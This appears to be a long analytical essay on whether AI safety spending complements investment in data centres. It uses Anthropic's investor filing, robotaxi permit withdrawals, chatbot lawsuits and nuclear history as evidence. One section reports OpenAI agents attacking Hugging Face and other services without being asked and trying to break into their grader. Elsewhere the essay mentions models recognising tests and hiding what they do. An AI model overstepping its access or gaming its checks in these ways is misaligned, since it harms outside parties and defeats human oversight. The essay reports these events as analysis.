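According to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, a failure by an AI company can hurt its investors through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment or lost trust among business customers. Safety work can reduce all of these, but its connection to some is stronger than to others.

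Advocates who argue that safety and infrastructure investment are complements most often cite customers' trust. A bank that fears an AI agent will move money to the wrong account won't buy the agent, however many data centres can run it. The investor Geoff Ralston, in *How profits can drive AI safety*, compares AI safety with cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that in his view makes online business possible and doesn't slow it down. Ralston runs a fund that invests in AI safety companies, so he has a financial interest in the comparison.

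Safety earns customers' trust only if they can recognise it. If they can't tell a well-tested agent from a badly tested one, the careless company makes the same sales at lower cost. Ralston's fund backs the AI Underwriting Company, which is developing insurance standards for AI agents. Such a standard could help buyers identify well-tested agents, provided that agents that are unsafe in practice can't meet it.

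Safety can also drive customers away, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in October, in the filing required before it could sell shares to the public, the company warned investors that the dispute might lead other customers to delay buying, decide not to buy or demand extra protection in their contracts. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label in September. In the model's terms, Anthropic's refusal to sell for dangerous uses lowered the chance that some of its infrastructure would stay in use, at least for a time.

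Insurance turns a small chance of a huge loss into a regular bill. An insurer that can check a company's safety work can charge it less, and the saving grows with the number of data centres and customers the policy protects. This works well for ordinary failures, but Anthropic warned that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might not have enough capacity to cover the worst ones. In that case, the company's owners would bear the loss until the company ran out of money, and the victims would bear the rest.

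Safety protects the return on a data centre most directly by helping to avoid a shutdown. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic thinks its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. The company told investors that this would make safety incidents and "regulatory intervention" more likely. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic's list took up 93 of 335 pages. The list is therefore good evidence that a shutdown could hurt the company, though it is little help in judging how likely one is.

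Security protects the income from each data centre even when nothing shuts down. A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it, and can then undercut the company or remove the model's safeguards. Guards, access controls and better software make theft harder, and they matter more as the company spends more on training. They also help a country keep its lead, so even a firm believer in the AI race has reason to want them. But a company that publishes its weights gains nothing from guarding them, and a well-guarded model can still be dangerous.

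### Safety research also needs data centres

The complements argument also works in the opposite direction, because infrastructure can make safety work more productive. A team that wants to know how an AI agent behaves in a power company's network can build a simulated network and run the agent in it thousands of times. If a data centre gives them more computing power, the same researchers can run more trials and test rarer situations.

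AI models do some of this research. Anthropic told investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", according to Nolan. If a company can use its chips to run models that do safety research, a shortage of human researchers limits it less.

However, companies can use the same chips to build more powerful models, and progress in ability is easier to measure than progress in safety. A programmer can check whether a model solved a problem, but a model that behaves well in a test may just have recognised the test. Automated research could therefore improve abilities faster than safety. More computing power would then widen the gap between the two, even as a company did more safety work. Anthropic also concedes that misaligned models could undermine the research they carry out, and that its ability to measure alignment may decline as models get better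 at hiding what they are doing.

Whether a new data centre improves safety on balance therefore depends on how much of its computing power the owner devotes to safety research. If a company reserved a fixed share of every new data centre for safety research, that research would grow with its infrastructure, though a fixed share may not be enough if more powerful models are harder to make safe.

### Good for the country, bad for the company

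Companies may not be eager to pay for safety, even if it protects such expensive assets. One possible reason is that a company's failure also damages its competitors, as in the airship example. According to Ortutay, Anthropic warned investors that a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI could hurt the company, even if its own models had caused no harm.

Suppose five companies each own data centres worth $20 billion, and a disaster at any of them would put all five out of business. One company could spend $1 billion to make itself two percentage points less likely to cause the disaster. That would save the company about $400 million on average, so it won't spend the money. But the spending would save the five companies together about $2 billion, twice the cost.

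Delay also costs a company more than it costs the country. When an American developer holds back a model for two months, some of its customers switch to another American developer, whose data centres earn the money instead. Suppose a two-month test raises the chance of staying in use from 0.90 to 0.95, and each month of delay costs the company 5% of its maximum income but the country only 1%. The company's expected income falls from 90% of the maximum to 86%, while the country's rises from 90% to 93%. The test therefore makes safety and infrastructure substitutes for the company but complements for the country.

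A rule that equally delays every domestic developer removes most of this difference, though customers might still switch to a Chinese developer. If enough did, the country's loss would approach the company's, and the race argument would apply. But many of the highest-paying customers, such as banks and defence contractors, are probably the least willing to switch.

Timing makes the problem worse, because a delay reduces the next quarter's sales while an avoided disaster never shows up in the company's results. A company that discounts future income by 10% a year values avoiding a $1 billion loss in five years at $620 million today. If its managers discount by 30%, because they expect to have left by then or because investors are impatient, the figure falls to $270 million.

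A company discounts the future even more heavily when it may not survive. If it has an 80% chance of surviving each year, it has about a one-in-three chance of still existing in five years to benefit from safety work. A start-up that will run out of money in March unless it releases a model in February gains nothing from a safety test that ends in April. A disaster also can't cost its owners much more than the bankruptcy they already expect.

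The leading developers are not in that position, but they have made spending commitments that make delay more expensive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. It will presumably have to pay most of that whether or not a model is ready. A company with heavy fixed costs and a large stake in its own future has stronger reasons both to prevent a disaster and to release its models on time, so it isn't obvious whether big infrastructure commitments increase or reduce its safety effort.

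Anthropic's disclosures to investors fit the gap between private and national interests fairly well. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the company will slow development only if the whole industry does. He adds that its main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on overseeing AI systems, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept developing technology they believed could cause human extinction, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

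Investors may add to that pressure. Morningstar advises them to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow Anthropic's releases or limit how it makes money from its best models. Basu reports that Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". That suggests he thinks such decisions would be harder with public shareholders, although OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at the time from private investors, who also want a return.

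A company can also spend more on safety than is good for the country. If one developer wins customers from another by publishing longer safety reports, its gain is the other's loss, and nobody is safer unless the reports reflect better models. Companies therefore have stronger private reasons to pay for safety that customers notice than to prevent rare disasters that would hurt everyone.

### Federal land in return for security

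A government can narrow the gap by offering companies something they want in exchange for safety measures they wouldn't otherwise choose. President Biden tried this shortly before leaving office. In an order of 14 January 2025, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), he told the defence and energy secretaries each to find at least three federal sites, if possible, where companies could build data centres for frontier models. Construction was to begin by January 2026, with the data centres running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

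Biden justified the programme partly with the race narrative, writing that competitors were already "racing to take the lead" in AI. But he attached several conditions to the land:

- The secretaries had to consider an applicant's safety and security measures when choosing among proposals.
- Leaseholders had to follow standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security that also covered model weights.
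- Data centre owners or operators had to sign an agreement with the federal AI Safety Institute to help it study and evaluate models that anyone developed, ran or stored on the site.
- They had to take part, where appropriate, in regular assessments of what those models meant for national security.

The security standards were the firmest of these. The agreement on evaluations gave government testers access, but the order didn't require a model to pass any test or allow the institute to stop its release. A company could also avoid all the conditions by building on private land. The leases had many terms unrelated to AI safety, including a requirement for new clean power to match the data centre's electricity use hour by hour, so if a company had turned the offer down, nobody could have been sure that security was the reason.

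President Trump revoked the order six months later. *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House), dated 23 July 2025, offered large data centre projects loans, grants, tax incentives, lighter environmental review and federal land. It made leases on military bases subject to "security and force protection considerations", but included no requirement to protect model weights or to let the government evaluate models. Trump also wanted to put the United States "further into the lead". Both presidents therefore used the race to justify building data centres on federal land, but only the earlier order attached safety conditions.

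The repeal came before any data centre was due to start construction under Biden's terms, so the order provides no evidence on whether the exchange works. Under the model, it might work. Safety effort normally adds to delay, but a government can reverse this by giving faster permits to companies that meet a security standard. If the permit comes six months sooner and the security work takes two months, the data centre opens four months early. At 2% a month, that adds about 8% to its value, even if the security never prevents a theft. Any improvement in its chance of staying in use would add more.

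The exchange works only if companies can't get the faster permit without providing the security. Trump's order gave away most of what the government had to offer, and a company that already has quick permits, federal land and a loan won't accept new conditions for them. A future administration could still attach conditions to the next round of benefits. Protecting model weights would be a sensible first requirement, because it appeals both to people who worry about China and to people who worry about safety, and engineers can design the protection into a building while they wait for its power supply.

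Faster permits are less useful for encouraging tests of the models themselves. A company benefits from a faster permit once, before the building opens, but may run dozens of models there over the following years. To get those models tested, the government would need to write continuing access for evaluators into the lease, as Biden did, and be willing to enforce it after the company had spent billions on the site.

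### Trust as a sales argument

Jensen Huang put the complements argument briefly in September, when he said that "safety is how trust is earned", as Basu reported. In June he had accepted that AI needed some government regulation and safety standards, and compared it with the car, which society learned to live with by building sidewalks and crosswalks, according to Fortune (2026). On 2 December he called for AI agents to have only the permissions they need, to be monitored continuously, and to be tested before release by opposing teams that attack and defend them in a simulated environment, according to EconoTimes' *Jensen Huang Calls for Stronger AI-Agent Safeguards at GTC Washington, D.C* (2026).

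Yet Huang opposes slowing development, and at the White House in September he pressed Dario Amodei over his warnings about AI (Stan, 2026, *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House*). These positions are consistent under the model. Limiting an agent's permissions takes almost no time, so even a small reduction in failures makes it worthwhile. A general slowdown consists almost entirely of delay, and someone who doubts Amodei's warnings will expect little benefit from it.

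They also suit Nvidia's business. Simulated testing runs on chips, and a slowdown could mean fewer chip orders. In one announcement, the company markets products that both make agents' tools faster and give organisations more control over how agents operate (NVIDIA, 2026). Huang may well be right about permissions and monitoring, but a seller of infrastructure is likely to notice the safety measures that complement infrastructure and overlook the others.

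A more serious objection is that talk of trust can replace safety measures. The controls in the September accord carried no penalties, and companies apparently could choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg said the accord's purpose was to assure Americans that the technology was trustworthy. Trump promoted data centres on the same occasion but did not make any of them conditional on the controls.

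Reassuring investors without improving safety can leave them worse off. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and will bring in $10.8 billion if it stays in use and nothing otherwise. If the true chance of it staying in use is 0.90, its expected income is $9.72 billion, so nobody should build it. If an agreement persuades investors that the chance is 0.95 without changing the true chance, they will expect $10.26 billion and go ahead, losing $280 million on average. Anyone who cites the complements argument in support of an agreement should therefore be able to name something that companies will do differently because of it.

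### When more safety means more deployment

Even real improvements in safety can increase the total danger. If safety and infrastructure are complements, a company that makes its models safer has a reason to build more data centres and use the models in more places. Suppose it runs ten services, each with a 10% chance of a serious failure, so it should expect one failure. Better safety then halves the chance to 5%, which gives hospitals and power companies more confidence, and the company expands to 30 services. It should now expect one and a half failures. Stafford and colleagues found a similar result in their model of two rival states, where a modest improvement in safety led both states to deploy more powerful technology.

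The expansion may still be worth it. Thirty useful services with one or two failures could be much better than ten with one, if a company can repair the failures and compensate for them. But if a single failure could kill thousands of people or can't be reversed, the number of failures matters more than the benefits of each service.

Safety work that prevents only minor failures could remove the warnings that lead governments to prepare for major ones. This is a reason to report near misses publicly, so that legislators can learn from failures that safety work kept from hurting anyone.

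The complements argument also affects how donors and governments should spend money on safety. If a type of safety work pays for itself, AI companies will probably do it anyway, and a donor who funds it may only be saving them the expense. Public money should achieve more when it funds safety work that isn't profitable. Ralston thinks most safety work can be profitable, but he writes that "purely profit-driven solutions" probably won't address threats to human existence from misaligned systems, or permanent surveillance states. He wants public investment and international cooperation to deal with them.

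The model helps explain why profit is too weak an incentive there. A company's infrastructure can't lose more than its whole value, so its owner loses as much from a lawsuit that closes a service for good as from a catastrophe that kills everyone. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. If a company worth $1 trillion could cause a disaster that did $10 trillion of damage, protecting its own value would give it at most a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the disaster.

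## What AI safety failures have done to deployment and investment

The model that treats safety and infrastructure investment as complements requires an estimate of how likely a safety failure is to take a service out of use. Most AI companies haven't operated long enough to provide one. Driverless cars have the longest record because they need permits, which regulators can withdraw.

### Cruise and Waymo

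In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi ran her over and dragged her 20 feet as it pulled in to the kerb, seriously injuring her. Before the end of the month, regulators had accused Cruise of withholding details and California's Department of Motor Vehicles had rescinded its permit, according to Fortune (2024). Cruise then took its cars off the streets across the United States. It recalled all 950 of them for a software update, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*.

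GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, 14 months after the accident, while Cruise was still working through its plan to restart. Wessling (2024) reported in *GM will no longer fund Cruise’s robotaxi development* that GM had put more than $10 billion into the company by then. Honda said it had invested $852 million.

The accident was not the only reason GM stopped funding Cruise. GM blamed the time and money it would take to expand, and an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market", in a statement quoted in IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*. Cruise lost $3.48 billion in 2023, about $2.6 billion of it before the accident if losses were steady through the year. GM invested another $850 million in June 2024, so it presumably still expected Cruise to recover eight months after Cruise lost its permit.

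Cruise might have survived the accident if it had been profitable, and GM might have tolerated its losses for longer if the accident had not happened. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, said that running taxis was "not our core business", according to CleanTechnica (2024). Cruise's founder, Kyle Vogt, who had left a month after the accident, called GM "a bunch of dummies" for giving up. Another article in Fortune (2024) describes something similar at Uber. One of its self-driving cars killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, and the company sold its self-driving business two years later while trying to become profitable. In both cases an accident made it harder for a large company to keep paying for a division that was already losing money.

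Cruise's failure doesn't seem to have hurt its competitor Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. California withdrew only Cruise's permit. When GM gave up on robotaxis, Waymo was still operating in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix despite the concerns of city leaders, according to Planetizen's *GM Nixes Robotaxi Division* (2024). It now provides more than half a million rides a week. Waymo might have grown even faster without the accident, but it also lost a rival. Cruise's failure did not cause the loss of confidence in a whole technology that Wooldridge fears, and most of the cost fell on Cruise's owners.

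The DMV has since restricted Waymo's driverless service. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says the closure incident caused no injuries or collisions. On 11 November the DMV declared Waymo's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, although the DMV has no authority outside California.

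Waymo had begun offering freeway trips in California a year earlier, and had already suspended them nationwide from May to late July because of similar incidents. Waymo had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Rides on ordinary streets continue, so the ban has undone part of Waymo's expansion but left its main service intact. The DMV has not said when it will decide whether to lift the ban.

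Waymo's average safety record didn't protect it. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, found 68% fewer crashes over roughly 50 million miles, with 1.28 per million miles for Waymo's cars against 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The advantage varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026).

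The DMV was judging specifically whether the cars could recognise a construction zone. They kept failing to do so after Waymo tried to fix the problem, and a low average crash rate doesn't mean that road workers are safe around them. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo changes its software so often that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. He also thinks the cars have to become "magnitudes safer" for the company to expand. At the institute's crash rate, the cars would have 64 crashes in 50 million miles and 640 in 500 million, and any one of them could lead a regulator to act.

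A company that wants to keep its permit has to prevent the failures that regulators notice, as well as those that injure the most people. For example, Waymo could have improved its average safety further and still lost access to freeways.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

A chatbot needs no permit in the United States, so people who think one has harmed them have mostly gone to court. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). More than a dozen private suits are also pending. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states.

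So far, these suits are small relative to OpenAI's finances. In late September, after Florida had sued, OpenAI was reportedly seeking investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A $1 billion judgment would be about 0.07% of that. A court order to change the product, such as a requirement to check every user's age, could cost more.

Character.AI, which offers chatbots as companions, went bankrupt two days before the attorneys general sued OpenAI. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that the company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. In early December, a buyer won its platform at auction, subject to court approval, for a little over $32 million, about 3% of the company's former value.

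Character.AI was already in a weak position before the worst of its legal trouble, so its case is weaker evidence that safety failures destroy investments than it first appears. In August 2024, two months before the first widely reported suit over a user's death, Google hired both of its founders and licensed its technology, and the company lost the people who had built its models. A companion service also has to pay for computing power whenever someone chats, and many of its users pay nothing.

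Character.AI's safety failures did weaken its business. In late 2025 it stopped minors from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and so lost part of its young audience. OpenAI could make a similar change and still sell its models to programmers and banks, but Character.AI had little else to sell. A fair test of the lawsuits' effect would compare Character.AI with companion services of the same size that had not been sued. Without that comparison, the bankruptcy shows at most that lawsuits can contribute to the failure of a small company that depends on the disputed product.

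Character.AI's service has survived, and the company announced that it would keep running under the new owner without the accounts and data of users under 18. The previous owners lost most of their investment, but the service still uses chips to answer users' messages. Investors in a failed AI company can therefore fare very differently from investors in the data centres it rents.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

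The most alarming failure of a frontier developer seems to have cost it very little money. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to do. They also tried to break into the program grading their work, as Amodei describes in the first of his two essays on pacing. One target was Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. In July OpenAI disclosed that the agents had accessed four more public services in the same incident, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*.

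Amodei called the economic damage "minimal" and noted that nobody was hurt. He worried that within six to 12 months, a group of agents that was more capable but no worse aligned could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

OpenAI kept launching products and seeking investment. Basu reports that on 29 September it presented a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. During Sam Altman's speech, the New York Times published an article saying that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings months before the attacks. The valuation OpenAI was then seeking from private investors was 40% above the $1 trillion that newspapers had mentioned in June for a possible share sale. Both figures are reported targets that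 no one had paid, but OpenAI would probably not have raised its price that much if its investors were pulling out.

The incident may have affected OpenAI's plan to go public. On 11 September Altman ruled out a share sale in 2026, saying that "given everything happening with safety" this would be "an ill-advised moment" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). But OpenAI had been leaning towards 2027 since at least late June, a month before it disclosed the four additional targets. A major consideration then was SpaceX's share sale, after which the share price had jumped and then quickly tumbled. War with Iran was also unsettling the markets. Safety concerns may have confirmed a delay that OpenAI already wanted for financial reasons.

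Altman told Fortune that OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". If he is right, some of the safety measures he has in mind would lower the company's returns, at least as shareholders see them, which counts against a simple version of the complements argument. He also told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced work. The incident seems to have changed AI sellers' plans more than buyers' plans.

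Revenue elsewhere in the industry kept growing. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The company also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%. Worry about agents could have contributed, but few companies of that size could keep more than doubling their revenue every three months, and Anthropic mainly blamed its losses on expensive computing contracts.

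Investors may have stayed calm because the incident did so little damage. Some may have found it encouraging, since agents that can break into a company's systems without being told to can probably do other difficult work when asked. The argument that safety and infrastructure investment are complements depends on customers losing trust in a product when they hear of a failure, but this failure also showed how capable the product was.

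The longest interruption to a frontier model came in June, when the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. At the earlier example's rate of 2% a month, a data centre left idle for twenty days would lose about 1.3% of its value. The real loss was presumably smaller, because Anthropic could run its older models on the same chips.

### Why residents oppose data centres

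Local opposition has held up far more AI infrastructure than any AI accident has. In the first three months of 2026, opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 American data centre projects worth about $130 billion, roughly as much as in all of 2025 (Data Center Watch, *Q1 2026*). State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks. Members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums across 14 states, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting one. The number of opposition groups doubled to 833 (Stan, 2026, *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*).

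Opponents blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). That is about half the first quarter's total value.

These totals overstate the financial damage because they combine cancelled projects with delayed ones. If opponents had delayed all $130 billion of projects by three months and cancelled none, the owners would have lost roughly $8 billion at 2% a month. They would have lost less if they had not yet bought the chips, which lose value quickly. Developers can also build somewhere else, and TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that developers have begun to fight back and win some disputes.

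People who oppose data centres mostly give reasons other than fear of AI, so better safety work might not win them over. Data Center Watch describes a movement concerned with energy, water, land use and electricity bills, and residents also complain about noise. The resulting laws address the same complaints. In March, for example, South Dakota's governor signed two laws imposing new requirements on large data centres to cover infrastructure costs, Data Center Watch reports.

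The timing also suggests that fear of AI is not the main cause of opposition to data centres. Opposition surged in the first quarter and eased in the second, before OpenAI's July disclosures and the public alarm in September. If fear of AI were the main cause, opposition figures for the second half of 2026 should rise sharply, including in places where new data centres have their own power supply and use little water.

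People's stated reasons for opposing a data centre can be misleading, however. A planning board can usually reject a building because of its noise or water use, but it has no power over what a model might do in five years. Someone who fears AI therefore has good reason to talk about water at a hearing. Researchers could address this by asking half of a survey sample about a data centre for AI and the other half about an identical one for streaming films. The difference in opposition between the two groups would be a fair measure of how much AI itself matters.

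Some supporters of the build-out blame China for opposition to data centres. In September Trump wrote of a conspiracy against AI and data centres that pleased only China. A foreign government could spread hostile messages online, and it would gain if America built fewer data centres. But opponents are active in 49 states, and most Republicans in the Annenberg poll opposed a data centre in their own community. Residents say they object because they expect to pay more for electricity and live beside a noisy building. Even if a developer could show that China had paid for an advertisement repeating those complaints, they could still be true and the developer would still have to answer them.

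Local opposition to data centres is a serious risk to investment in AI infrastructure, but it is poor evidence that safety and infrastructure investment are complements. Testing a model for dangerous abilities does not reduce the noise from its data centre. A developer that wants local approval would do better to pay for power lines and water-saving cooling.

### Does a reputation for safety win business?

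Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon produced evidence on both sides. The Pentagon, a very large customer, punished the company for refusing its terms. Axios reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the refusal, which suggests that many consumers admired the company's decision.

The downloads are weak evidence even about consumers. The app is free to download, the dispute was in the news, and some people may have wanted to support a company that had stood up to the Trump administration. It would be more useful to know how many of the people who downloaded the app were paying customers six months later.

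Anthropic's revenue is also weak evidence that a reputation for safety sells. It has grown enormously, but businesses may buy the company's models because they write good code. Isolating the effect of reputation would require comparing sales of two models of equal ability and price, one of which buyers believe to be safer.

Many buyers choose on price. American businesses widely use cheap Chinese open-weight models, even though at least one of them, Kimi K3, has weak safeguards against misuse. A firm that uses such a model to sort invoices cares whether it sorts them correctly, but has no commercial reason to care whether it would also help a criminal.

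Buyers therefore probably reward safety when a failure would hurt them. A passenger wants a driverless taxi that doesn't crash, but a chatbot's user gains little from its safeguards against biological weapons, which mostly protect other people. Companies will find it easier to sell reliability than protection against misuse, even if misuse could do more harm.

Honesty about a product's limits may also help. Reimer told Sataua that people accept technology more readily when they understand its limitations, and that Waymo's customers should know how much its cars depend on remote staff. Cruise's experience is consistent with this, since regulators accused it of both hiding details and running an unsafe service. Nobody can know how long Cruise would have kept its permit if it had reported everything immediately.

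### Which channels have support so far

The table lists the ways a safety failure could reduce the return on AI infrastructure or deployment, with the best evidence for each.

| Channel | Best evidence | Evidence against | Support so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators halt the service | Cruise's permit, Waymo's freeway ban | Waymo's street service continued | Strong for driverless cars |
| Victims sue | Character.AI's bankruptcy | The company was already weak; OpenAI kept seeking billions | Limited to a small company |
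| Customers leave | The Pentagon dispute helped Anthropic's downloads | Price often matters more; no visible exodus from OpenAI | Weak |
| One company's failure hurts others | OpenAI's incident led to demands on the whole industry | Waymo grew after Cruise's accident | Weak commercially, stronger politically |
| Communities block data centres | $130 billion of projects in one quarter | Residents object mainly to bills, water and noise | Strong, but mostly unrelated to AI safety |

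The two clearest shutdowns happened to companies that needed a permit. California could remove Cruise's cars within weeks, but no American agency had routine power to withdraw ChatGPT when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. How likely a failure is to halt a service therefore depends partly on the law. Requiring a permit gives a company a financial reason to prevent failures, because its cars or data centres earn nothing if it loses the permit.

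This makes the complements argument partly circular when people use it to support regulation. If the risk of a shutdown exists mainly because of the rules, they can't treat it as a fact of the market. They can still argue that a rule does what it should by making a company bear more of the harm it causes. OpenAI's investors did not visibly react to the attacks, so opponents of permits can't easily claim that companies already have enough commercial reason to be careful.

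Not needing a permit also doesn't guarantee that a company can keep its products on sale, as Anthropic found in June. Waymo has the advantage of knowing what it must demonstrate to return to the freeways.

Political effects can also spread further than commercial ones. After OpenAI's agents misbehaved, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and in September six companies promised outside audits. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, wrote that more people had asked him about AI in the preceding week than in the ten years he had been discussing it before then. Hyams sits on the board of a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, so his acquaintances may not be typical, but the change in attention was real. It hasn't yet reduced any developer's income by an amount visible to outsiders.

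All these failures were small compared with the ones that worry Amodei. The worst in this record injured or killed individuals, and the agents' attack did little economic damage. Investors who dismissed that attack might react very differently if an AI system shut down a country's hospitals for a week.

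## Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Nuclear technology has a longer and grimmer record than AI, with an arms race between two superpowers and three accidents that led countries to idle or close undamaged reactors. People on both sides of the AI debate cite this history, and each side tends to pick the parts that suit it. Asking the same four questions of every case makes that harder:

1. Did people judge the rival's progress correctly?
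2. Did the race weaken safety?
3. Did a failure reduce later use of the technology?
4. Does the likeness to AI hold where it matters for the argument?

### The German bomb

Britain and the United States began working on an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) dates the peak of American fears to mid-1942. The physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew as much as the Americans, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no intelligence about German work and assumed that German scientists were as capable as his own. At about the same time, the Germans decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare, and kept only a modest programme of reactor research.

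Compton's assumption was reasonable in early 1942, but the evidence against it grew. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied that he could not accept this conclusion as final while any real doubt remained. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that followed Allied troops to inspect German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves was apparently not fully convinced until the spring of 1945.

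Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos when it became clear that there was no race. The others kept working on a weapon that the United States then used against Japan, which had no bomb. Groves wanted proof that Germany had no bomb project, and nobody can get such proof about a hostile country in wartime. An official who demanded proof that China isn't racing to superintelligence would never get it either. In Groves's defence, a Nazi bomb would have been so terrible that even a small chance of one justified a large effort. The case is therefore stronger evidence that a race is hard to stop than that starting this one was foolish.

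Despite their fear of Germany, the physicists working on the atomic bomb checked for the worst accident they could think of. In 1942 they calculated whether a bomb might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere, and concluded that it would not. The check took very little time, so nobody knows what they would have done if it had taken a year.

### The missile gap

The next rival was the Soviet Union, which tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the first two satellites that autumn. CIA (1975) traces the "missile gap" controversy to a December 1957 intelligence estimate. American analysts judged then that the Soviet missile programme had "an extremely high priority", and in August 1958 they thought the Soviet Union could have 100 operational ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960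 presidential campaign.

Satellite photographs and other secret sources settled the matter in late 1961. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (State Department, Office of the Historian, 1961) shows that the agencies sharply cut their estimate of current Soviet strength in September, though the head of Air Force intelligence dissented. Both views can be checked against a later estimate, also published by the Office of the Historian.

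| Estimate | Period | Estimated Soviet ICBM force | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies, August 1958 | 1961 or 1962 | Perhaps 500 missiles | 4 launchers in 1961 |
| Agencies, September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | 4 launchers |
| Air Force intelligence, September 1961 | Mid-1961 | About 50 launchers | 4 launchers |
| Agencies, September 1961 | Mid-1963 | 75–125 launchers | 105–120 launchers in October 1963 |
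| Air Force intelligence, September 1961 | Mid-1963 | About 250 launchers | 105–120 launchers in October 1963 |

The later figures leave out launchers at the Soviet test range. The 1958 figure was so inaccurate partly because the analysts had estimated what Soviet factories *could* produce. Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design, while their propaganda suggested a large force. Estimates of Chinese AI based on China's money, engineers and electricity can go wrong in the same way, since they measure what China could do if it chose to.

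The alarm over the missile gap was partly justified, however. The agencies were right that the Soviet Union had some 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of American allies in Europe. And although the agencies were badly wrong about how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had at the time, their forecast for 1963 proved roughly correct because the second generation of Soviet ICBMs arrived quickly.

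In *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a talking paper, CIA staff accepted that the estimates had contributed to the crisis but denied that they had caused it. They blamed the way Soviet missile and space successes had affected officials and the public. The agency had an interest in this account, and the Air Force had an interest in high estimates because it would operate most of the new American missiles. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the defence secretary admitted that with better information it would not have needed so large an arsenal. He added that the American build-up had encouraged a Soviet one, as the theory of the security dilemma predicts.

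### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

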